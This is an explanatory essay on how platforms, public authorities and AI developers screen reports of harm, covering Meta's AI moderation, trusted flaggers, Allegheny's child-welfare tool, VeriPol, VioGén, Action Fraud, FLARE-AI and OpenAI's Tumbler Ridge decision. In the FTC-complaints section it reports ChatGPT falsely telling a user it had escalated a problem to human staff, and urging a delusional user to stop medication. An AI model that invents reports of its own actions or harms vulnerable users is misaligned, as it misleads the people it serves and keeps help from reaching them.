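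Meta launched an AI support assistant at the same time. It can take reports of scams, impersonation and "problematic content", and typically replies in under five seconds, though that time doesn't include a decision on the report. Someone reporting a scam on Facebook may therefore deal with a chatbot first, and a language model may then review the report. The assistant could save users from having to search for the right form.

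By June, the change had gone further than the announcement suggested. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Sources told the newspaper that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denied. Employees complained that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta also rejected.

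According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. This again raises the problem of selective labels, because reports that Meta closed unread have no reviewer decisions.

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian published accounts from several Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one of them describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that employees also said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. One insider tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

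Most of these complaints concern moderation, but human reviewers also handle user reports. One employee said even people who know someone at Meta now find it very difficult to reach anyone who can help. If so, the informal route that worked for the Axios reporter in 2023 may also be closing.

Human moderators spend their days looking at the worst material people post, and some are traumatised by it, which is a serious argument for automation. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that critics disapprove of people having to do this work, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when a machine takes over.

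### What outsiders have been able to check

Meta responded to the employees' criticism by saying that, in its own tests, the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. Nobody has independently verified these figures. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the available accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

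Even if they are correct, the gains may be modest. If human reviewers catch 600 of 1,000 violations, a system that finds 10% more would catch 660 and still miss 340.

An average can also hide worse results for some users. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 90 of them in English and 10 in Amharic. If the AI makes 72 mistakes in English and 15 in Amharic on the same cases, the total falls by 13% to 87, but Amharic speakers get 50% more mistakes. This is the kind of failure the employees described, so both they and Meta could be right.

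Meta also reports, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. That total includes all the content that nobody ever questioned. If people posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Meta doesn't give an equivalent rate in that document for user reports that it wrongly closed.

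It is also starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, a type of abuse they don't detect could be missed in enforcement and left out of the measurements. Having people read a random sample of content would reduce that risk.

Aswad, Carozza and the Oversight Board's two other co-chairs raised some of these points in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, soon after the March announcement. They thought the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in less widely used languages. They urged Meta to publish its test results to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

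Outside groups can only collect cases that people bring to them. Infobae reported that Repro Uncensored, which monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise fits the employees' accounts, but the group may have become better known, and a recorded incident isn't necessarily an error.

The leaked documents are stronger evidence than the test results or these counts. Several news organisations examined them, and the company disputed what the 2019 memo meant but didn't call it a fake. However, the documents show what employees wrote and estimated, which isn't always what the company did.

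### TikTok

TikTok seems to be moving in the same direction. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that in July 2026 TikTok revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, as it adopted new technology. It had already cut its moderation team in Singapore several times. The company might also move some of the Dublin work to business partners, so software may not replace all of those jobs.

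Job cuts don't show how TikTok ranks user reports or how many it closes unread, so they can't be used to compare the two companies' filters. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a partial comparison possible by requiring platforms to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and how many they process by automated means. But the automated total could combine notices that software sorted for a reviewer with notices it rejected outright.

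### Trusted flaggers

The DSA gives trusted flaggers priority over ordinary users. National regulators can accredit an organisation as a trusted flagger if it shows that it is accurate, independent of the platforms, and competent in a particular area of illegal content. They can suspend or withdraw the status if the organisation's reports are poor.

Giving priority to trusted flaggers can help reviewers find more valid reports. Suppose a platform's reviewers can read 1,000 reports a day, and trusted flaggers send 100. If 80% of the flaggers' reports are valid, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, reading the flaggers' reports first finds 80 valid reports and displaces about 10 valid ones from the public, a net gain of about 70. But if unread reports expire, those 10 are never reviewed, and they may concern harms that no flagger covers.

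*There is literally zero funding* examines the trusted flagger system from the flaggers' side. The researchers interviewed eight people from seven trusted flagger organisations, then held a workshop with several of them. When recruitment for the study began in October 2025, the EU had only 46 trusted flaggers. One organisation needed six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work to become accredited.

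Trusted flagger status comes with no funding. Staff fit the work around their other duties, and one interviewee knew of organisations that hadn't applied because there was no compensation. Priority therefore goes to causes whose supporters can afford to do the paperwork. The researchers expect under-represented communities to remain without a flagger, and they worry that the DSA will create the impression that someone is looking after these communities.

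Flaggers work only within the area for which they are accredited, and a victim may not be able to use one even if it covers her kind of harm. Some take reports from the public, and one gets 90% of its reports through an online form. Others look for illegal content themselves and rarely deal with individuals, or help only when they have time and the person has supplied enough detail.

Priority reporting channels can also be slow for the flaggers who use them. One interviewee said that Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per submission, so her team had to split up reports that it used to send in a single email. Another described a platform that accepted 10 at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. Some flaggers typed extra addresses into the free-text box but feared these wouldn't appear in the platform's confirmations or the public record.

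Platforms asked a third organisation for information again and then stopped replying. Another organisation reported content that it was certain broke a specific law, and platforms answered that the content didn't violate their terms of service, which didn't address whether it was illegal.

One interviewee thought platforms made reporting difficult on purpose because removals cost them revenue. The study can't establish this because the researchers didn't speak to platforms or regulators, and they say it isn't clear whether platforms were indifferent to the difficulty. Some of the trouble may be the ordinary result of a new law, since each platform has built its own process and the EU hasn't yet set common standards.

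The study concludes that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often, but its evidence is weak. It relies on what a few organisations said about their own experience, without comparing their reports with similar ones from the public. Flaggers at the workshop disagreed on whether to measure speed from when they sent a report or from when the platform acknowledged it. Results may also differ by subject. An organisation that reported intellectual property violations had "a very high success rate" and noted that these cases are more clear-cut than political ones.

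Some legal scholars object to giving priority to reports from selected organisations, partly because it gives those organisations unaccountable influence over what other people may post. Jacob van de Kerkhof, whose work the study cites, sees a particular danger when the flagger is a public authority, because the state could then have speech removed without ordering its removal. Accreditation and annual public reports provide some protection, but only if a regulator checks the reports and acts on bad ones.

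Common forms and direct software connections to each platform would save flaggers a good deal of time, and the European Commission already has the power to set such standards. The standards wouldn't help people whose cause has no flagger. A platform could help them by comparing the kinds of harm users report with the list of accredited organisations, and reserving some of its reviewers' time for the kinds that no organisation covers.

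## Automated screening of reports to public authorities

A robbery victim who wants the robber found can only ask the police, whereas a bank customer who gets no answer can go to an ombudsman or change banks. If a public authority closes a report, there is usually no investigation and, if the person who made it is in danger, no protection.

Public authorities can also do serious harm by acting on a report. In the threshold rule described earlier, the cost of a review, R, was a few dollars of staff time. When a review means a social worker questioning a family, or a detective treating a robbery victim as a liar, R also includes the harm to people who have done nothing wrong. An authority can't avoid that harm by hiring more staff to investigate every report.

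Of the four systems described below, only the UK's Action Fraud used software to decide which reports staff examined. The other three, in Pennsylvania and Spain, produced a score for staff who had already taken the report. They weren't strictly filters, but a low score could still result in no action.

### Child-maltreatment calls in Allegheny County

Child-maltreatment hotlines in the US receive over 4 million calls a year, about 15,000 of them in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began using software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to give them a score that helps with this decision.

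According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the tool uses public records about everyone connected with the case, including earlier contact with child welfare, the courts, public benefits and mental health services. It doesn't score what the caller says. One statistical model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home after an investigation. A second estimates how likely the hotline is to get another call about the child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases, and shows the worker the highest score for any child involved.

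Both models predict what officials and callers will do, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether someone is hurting a child. A neighbour who repeatedly calls without good reason could make the second model's prediction come true.

The worker still decides whether to investigate a call with a low score, so the score alone doesn't close it. But if any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the case gets a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The rules already required an investigation of some calls, such as those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the score.

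### The fault that tested the call workers

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of a family's history, so a family with a long record could look like one with none. Most of the scores workers saw were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

It would be unethical to deliberately show workers false scores about real children, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and her co-authors a rare chance to see whether workers followed bad scores. Their data covered 11,802 cases in which the worker had a choice.

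The workers did pay attention to the tool. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the tool's rules, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

But they also used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Later decisions supported their judgement, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases in that range whose score was too low and only 15% of the others. Even when a score for removal was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate as when the case had the mandatory label.

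Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, though the call itself may have justified some of the investigations in the mistakenly labelled cases.

"Too low" and "too high" are relative to the score the tool would have shown without the fault, and that score could also be wrong. Whether a family later received services is a better check, but this is known only for the cases that workers chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels.

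De-Arteaga and her colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the missing history was still visible. The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. Workers who had never worked without the tool might not do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

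Workers' distrust may also have helped. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a study in which call screeners had very little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a game of predicting what it would do.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny and elsewhere

After the tool's launch, the county investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. These changes don't show whether the tool or the workers narrowed the gap.

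Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made on its own and found that the tool's would have produced larger racial disparities. The county sent the researchers updated data in April 2022, when the tool was still in use, and their main findings held when they repeated the analysis.

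By contrast, *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection risk tool, suggests that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Across the whole sample, the estimated fall for Black children was 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. One possible explanation is that workers rely on stereotypes when they have no score, and a low score gives them better information.

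The two findings are compatible because Stapleton and colleagues compared a tool acting alone with people using it, while the experiment compared people who had a score with people who didn't. A tool can be more biased on its own than the staff who use it and still make their decisions less biased. Neither study supports making decisions from the score alone.

### VeriPol and false robbery reports

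Spain's National Police used software called VeriPol to estimate whether someone who reported a robbery had invented it. People invent robberies to claim insurance on a phone, for example. Because filing a false report is a crime, an honest victim whose report the software wrongly rated as likely false could become a suspect.

*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical model that calculates the probability that a robbery report is false. It was built from 1,122 reports filed in 2015. An experienced officer spent two years sorting reports into true and false, leaving out many uncertain ones, and ended with 534 true and 588 false. The researchers then trained the model to weigh the words and grammar of each report. "Lawyer" and "insurance" raised the probability that a report was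 false, while "bus" and "neighbour" lowered it. The model tended to rate longer and more detailed reports as true.

Some of these clues can count against real victims. A report was more likely to be rated false if it said the robber came from behind or wore a motorcycle helmet, or if it contained many negatives, as in "could not see". But a victim who really was attacked from behind can't describe the robber's face.

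At a threshold of 0.5, VeriPol classified 91.5% of reports correctly, meaning in agreement with one officer. It marked 52 of the 534 true reports (9.7%) as false. Real reports would be harder to classify, because the test left out the uncertain ones. On a sample of 659 reports, two other officers judged 37% and 61% of the true reports to be false, compared with 11% for VeriPol. If the alternative is an officer's hunch, VeriPol might have protected some honest people.

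How many honest people it would mark as liars depends heavily on how common lying is. Police had proved only 4% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015. The researchers thought the true share could be much higher, because 81% of robbery cases remained open, and they gave a rough estimate of 57%. That estimate came from a single police department, the one that had proved the most reports false. Applying VeriPol's test results to 10,000 reports gives very different outcomes under the two assumptions:

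| | If 4% are false | If 57% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports marked false | 371 | 5,283 |
| True reports marked false | 935 | 419 |
| Share of marked reports that are false | 28% | 93% |

If 4% of reports were false, most of the people whom the software marked as liars would be telling the truth. The real rate is probably higher, since some lies go undetected, but failing to catch a robber isn't evidence that the report was false.

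The police tried VeriPol for a week each in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017. They questioned people whose reports the software gave a high probability of being false, and 83.5% confessed. The paper treats this as the software's minimum precision, because some liars may not have confessed. But that assumes every confession was true, and the paper cites research on false confessions. An officer who believes the software has caught a liar may also press harder for a confession.

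The paper's table of results lists 80 closed cases, but its text gives a total of 64. An average June has about 15. Comparing either total with that average makes the software look more effective than it was, because the police also ran it on all robbery cases still open from earlier that year, and expert officers came to each city to supervise.

VeriPol went into use in October 2018. Police ran it on 49,702 complaints in 2019 and, using other evidence as well, concluded that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. The interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, that the software flagged about one complaint in 20 (*Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*). This is hard to reconcile with the published test, in which the software marked 9.7% of true reports as false. At that error rate, it should flag at least 9.7% of all reports. The ministry may have meant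 only the complaints that police confirmed as false, or stations may have used a stricter threshold.

Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many of them had no proper training and that some found the software inaccurate. They also write up complaints in their own words. One said, "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says". VeriPol was therefore partly analyzing the officer's wording, and its training course taught officers to write in a way the software could process.

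By 2022 the police were using the software on only 3,762 complaints, of which they found 511 (13.6%) to be false. Officers may have been running it mainly on complaints they already doubted, so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the software had improved.

Spain's police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because, the ministry said, it had no validity in court proceedings. *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), by the Spanish news organisation Civio, points out that this came shortly after a critical report from the University of Valencia and three months after publication of the EU's AI law, which classes polygraphs as high-risk. Civio had asked for VeriPol's technical specifications in 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release them, but Civio received only links to press releases.

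The Valencia researchers also had little data, so a later edition of their report, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), describes many of its conclusions about VeriPol as conjecture. One concern it raises is that such software could be unfair to people who speak poor Spanish or a dialect that was rare in the training reports.

### VioGén and women at risk from a partner

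Spain has used software called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour. The software weights the answers, adds them up, and grades the risk of another attack as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Police use the grade to help decide how much protection to provide.

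In Madrid in 2022, an algorithm rated the risk to Lobna Hemid as low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection. Her husband was released the next day after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* reports that 247 women have been killed after a VioGén assessment since 2007. It also cites a review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been graded as negligible or low risk.

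The grades may still have value despite that alarming 56%, because most women who report violence may be graded negligible or low. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the Spanish algorithm-auditing group Eticas, puts the share graded negligible at 45%. If, hypothetically, 80% of women were graded negligible or low, the other 20% would account for 44% of the killings, so a woman with a higher grade would be about three times as likely to be killed. The grades would then separate women by risk, but more than half of the deaths would still occur among women with little protection.

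Martínez Garay's report reaches a similar view from fuller data. VioGén is good at identifying low risk, since the great majority of women it grades as low risk suffer no further assault. It is less accurate at identifying high risk. Many women with high grades aren't assaulted again either, though police protection probably prevents some assaults. The report urges caution about blaming VioGén for failing to predict killings, because they are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces a great many false alarms, and no system could prevent them all.

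False alarms are easier to accept here than in Allegheny, because protecting a woman usually interferes very little with the man's rights. The ministry tolerates many false alarms to avoid leaving a woman in danger without help. When police protection is the only consequence, there is a good case for lowering the thresholds further, if enough officers are available.

This reasoning no longer holds when a court uses the grade. The Valencia team warns judges against relying on a high grade to restrict a man's liberty. A low grade can also be dangerous in court. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother, Itziar P., who asked a judge to forbid her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had assessed the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls.

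The Valencia team also found signs that VioGén protects women born outside Spain less well from further assaults and from being killed. The data were incomplete, and the team presents these signs as a reason to review the tool, not as a settled finding.

Outsiders have had trouble checking VioGén. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that published research on the tool is fairly positive, but that critics object because the researchers work on it with the government. Eticas (2024) says that it offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place, and that it began an external one in 2021 with a foundation that supports survivors. Eticas found that only 35% of the women in that audit knew their own risk grade, and a woman who doesn't know that the police consider her safe can't tell them what their questions missed.

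Officers can raise a grade if they think the danger is greater than the software estimates. They reportedly keep the automatic grade in 95% of cases. News coverage and Eticas' audit present this figure as current, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study, so officers may behave differently now. The police still relied heavily on VioGén in 2024, according to The Star, which also credits it with reducing repeat attacks overall.

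### Action Fraud

Action Fraud took reports of fraud and cybercrime and sent them to the City of London Police's National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which could pass them to a local force to investigate. The bureau received too many reports to examine them all, so it put them through a scoring matrix and criteria for manual review, according to the Home Office's *Attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*.

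A Home Office answer on the website Parallel Parliament lists some of the factors the bureau considered, including links to other reports and information about suspects. If there was enough evidence, a crime reviewer analysed the report and sent it to a police force. These factors relate more to whether the police can solve a case than to how badly it hurt someone. This is a defensible way to use a few detectives, but a pensioner who lost her savings to an untraceable caller could rank below someone who lost £200 to a seller with a known address, even though she may still need help if nobody can catch the caller.

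The service also lost reports for reasons unrelated to the score. The Home Office study found that local forces sometimes passed on crimes late or not at all. The study also found that nobody could update a report after completing it, so a victim who later found the fraudster's bank details would have had trouble adding them, even though they might have raised the score. The bureau's database held other reports in quarantine as security risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Know Fraud database became backlog dump*.

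Police forces could still drop reports that passed the scoring. HMICFRS's *Fraud*, a 2019 report by the police inspectorate, describes a force that took no further action on 96% of the cases it received from the bureau, including some with good evidence and an identified suspect. Staff told inspectors that their job was to "reduce demand". Even a perfect scoring system would have helped few victims there. The inspectors singled out this force as a bad example, and its figure isn't a national average.

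The underlying problem was a shortage of police. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy* (2023) says that fraud made up over 40% of crime but received less than 1% of police resources. With so few investigators, the police would have had to drop most reports under any system. It still mattered which reports were dropped, and outsiders had little means of judging how well the bureau chose them. The inspectorate checked how other crimes were recorded but not how the City of London Police recorded fraud, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found gaps in the published information on quality.

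Report Fraud has replaced Action Fraud, after the government promised a more efficient system that would supply better intelligence. Better intelligence could help the police connect reports about the same criminal when each loss alone may look too small to pursue, but it doesn't provide more detectives. The fairest way to judge the new service will be to count the reports its staff read and the reports local forces investigate.

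### Whether staff could overrule the score

| System | Could staff overrule it? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny tool | Yes, but not investigating a "mandatory" case required a supervisor's approval | Often. They didn't investigate about a third of "mandatory" cases |
| VeriPol | Yes. Officers decided what to do with the result | Many stopped using it. Checks fell by 92% between 2019 and 2022 |
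| VioGén | Yes. They could raise the grade | Rarely. They kept it in 95% of cases, on an old estimate |
| Action Fraud | Only if the report reached a reviewer | They had no opportunity to rescue a report they never saw |

Permission alone isn't enough to get staff to overrule a score. Allegheny's workers dropped the highest-scoring cases far more often than Spanish officers changed a VioGén grade, even though the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval. The Allegheny tool scored the family's records, but the workers had also heard the call, which gave them a separate source of information. A Spanish officer supplies the answers that VioGén adds up, so the grade may seem to confirm what the officer already thinks.

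A high rate of agreement can also mean that the score is usually right. The 95% figure doesn't show whether officers considered the grade before agreeing or never thought about it. The Allegheny study could test this because some of its scores were wrong. A police force could run a similar test in training, without putting anyone at risk, by giving officers old cases with altered grades and counting how many they correct.

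Overruling a tool also needs to be easiest when it rates a risk too low, because that mistake does the most harm. VioGén lets officers raise a grade. In Allegheny, the extra step applies only to dropping a high-scoring case, so a worker worried about a child with a low score can order an investigation without asking anyone.

A language model on a police force's non-urgent phone line would need the same safeguards before any staff member had heard the caller. It could let people report at any hour and in many languages, but a call handler who saw only the model's summary would depend on the summary's wording, much as VeriPol depended on the officer's. If the daughter in the invented example rang about her mother's carer and the summary read "query about cash withdrawals", the handler would have no reason to suspect abuse. Putting the recording beside the summary, with the caller's first sentence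 at the top, would give the handler a chance to notice it.

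## Reports of harm to and from AI developers

Companies that make chatbots also receive reports of harm about their products. Users write to customer support, researchers report security holes and other flaws, and the company's software flags conversations that look dangerous. Sometimes the company has to decide whether to warn an outsider, such as the police. Any warning it sends enters another organisation's reporting channel.

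### How people reach the companies

In August 2026, OpenAI's page *How can I contact support?* directed ChatGPT users to a chat window where a virtual assistant answered first. The page listed what to have ready "if the bot can't resolve your issue and a human agent joins", but included no guarantee that an agent would join and no estimate of the wait.

The page asks for the steps that led to the problem, the time, the browser version, and screenshots without personal or sensitive data. These instructions suit a failed login, but a report of psychological harm consists almost entirely of sensitive data, and the page gives no separate way to submit one. A post on OpenAI's community forum is titled "Support tickets are automatically closed when I reply", though the title shows only what one user believed was happening.

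Researchers have their own forms for reporting flaws in AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such flaws, four of them run for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bugcrowd and HackerOne are platforms for security reports.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
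| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |

A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, so only the last form is meant for harm that has already happened. Even researchers can find the boundaries confusing. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone words a request to make the model misbehave, but its programme accepts reports of only three. It directs reports about the model's content elsewhere. The comparison omits response times, which would matter to someone choosing between these routes.

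### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some ChatGPT users have complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The news site Gizmodo requested a year's complaints about ChatGPT for its article *This Was Trauma by Simulation* and received 93. Some were about trouble cancelling subscriptions or scams by fake ChatGPT sites. Gizmodo printed eight, most of them about alleged psychological harm.

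In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She hadn't raised it with OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. A person in Virginia, who had stayed awake for over 24 hours in fear of assassination, asked for a human at OpenAI to contact them immediately.

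According to a user in Pennsylvania, ChatGPT said several times that it had escalated a problem with lost files to human support, that it was contacting the support team every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming. It later said that it had contacted nobody. If the account is right, the user stopped looking for help because of a report that didn't exist, and OpenAI's support team would have had no record of it.

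The user also wrote that ChatGPT had admitted to putting the brand before customers. That is weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions, because a chatbot that makes up an escalation can also make up a motive. A chatbot that can't contact staff should say so and give the address of the form, and one that can should give a case number that the user can check.

These complaints can't show how often ChatGPT harms people or how many people fail to reach OpenAI. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo couldn't verify them, and OpenAI didn't reply to its request for comment. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, most of whom would probably never think to write to the FTC. People OpenAI had helped would also have had less reason to write.

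But the complaints show how hard it would be to filter such reports. One person accuses OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint". Another complaint reads like a legal filing and is labelled "testimony from within the system itself", so ChatGPT may have written part of it. A filter that closed implausible or machine-written reports might discard both, yet someone who has lost touch with reality while using a chatbot may well write like this. The "soulprint" complaint ends with a plea for help from someone who feels "very alone", and a reviewer could respond to that plea without deciding whether the theft took place.

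Anthropic, like OpenAI, has faced a complaint about unanswered support messages. The customer, whose complaint FedScoop published, paid $100 a month for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and said they had written to support repeatedly. The complaint was about usage limits, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated a report of harm.

### A standard report for AI flaws

Many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or they tell only one developer even though other companies' models may have the same flaw. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says this is partly because researchers lack legal protection and there is no system for distributing reports. Company policies are another obstacle. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities,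 but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. The policies concentrated on technical faults, while harmful content dominated actual incidents.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors proposed a standard report with rules for good-faith testing, such as protecting users' privacy and not harming them. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, compares this to the practice in computer security. Longpre and his co-authors also called for legal protection for researchers who follow the rules and a centre to pass reports to every affected developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that, with such a centre, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

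Longpre and colleagues have since built a form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the sender answers "yes" to the third question, the form stops the ordinary process and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, including some for details that developers need but most forms omit, such as whether the person used a model on its own website or inside another company's product.

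The sender can keep the finished report or send it to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. This saves researchers from entering the same details repeatedly, but it can also mean that more people have to read each report. If 30 organisations each spend 12 minutes on a report, they use six hours of staff time, all of it wasted if the report is fabricated, like those curl used to receive. A centre that checked each report once before passing it on would avoid much of this waste, but a report it wrongly rejected would reach none of the organisations.

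The proposal is still at an early stage. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* calls FLARE-AI a working demo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in its development, and several organisations have committed to connecting with it, but that doesn't mean they have replaced their own forms. The form's developers have tested prototypes with security researchers, but they leave to future work whether it increases reporting or speeds up the handling of reports.

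### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after systems that scan for misuse flagged it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reports.

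The software had flagged her conversations several times in June 2025, and employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). British Columbia's later lawsuit alleges that the reviewers concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold" for a credible and imminent threat (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the police but didn't, and that she evaded its ban with a second account (Fortune, 2026).

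The software flagged the conversations and people read them, so this wasn't a missed report in the usual sense. But no warning reached anyone outside OpenAI who could have visited the user. Banning her account also did little to reduce the danger, because OpenAI could no longer monitor that account and hadn't told anyone else to watch her.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. Global News quotes her as saying the threshold for telling the police was now more flexible, because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence". Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), the company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection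 of people who return after a ban.

A rule that requires a target, a means and a date has the same weakness as a form with too many required fields, because some people who are planning violence will never mention all three to a chatbot.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun improving its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If so, the company apparently didn't apply the new rules to the account it had banned in June. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider telling the police. Such a review is sensible after any threshold is lowered, since cases closed under the old rule otherwise stay closed, and it takes relatively little work if staff start with the cases a reviewer had wanted to refer.

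There is a case for a high threshold, because R, the harm done by passing on a warning, here includes sending armed police to someone who may have been writing a novel. Suppose reviewers recommend 500 accounts a year for referral, and one belongs to a person who will go on to kill. Telling the police about all of them means 499 unnecessary visits. If the police could prevent the killing half the time, the referrals are worthwhile as long as one killing is more than about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which most people would probably accept. But if software referred 500,000 conversations that merely mentioned a shooting, and the same one person was among them, a killing would have to be about a million times as bad, and the police couldn't keep up. The reviewers' recommendation matters so much in the lawsuit because it would have separated this account from a great many harmless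 ones.

The outcome makes the right decision look more obvious than it may have been in June 2025. Judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province's claims include negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It wants damages, including the cost of a new school, and changes to ChatGPT. It also objects to OpenAI's guidelines for the model, in which it says the company told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". Families had already filed seven US lawsuits in April, and Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports 30 more by people who were at the shooting.

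OpenAI has defended its silence partly on privacy grounds. The province replies that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy didn't require the company to do so.

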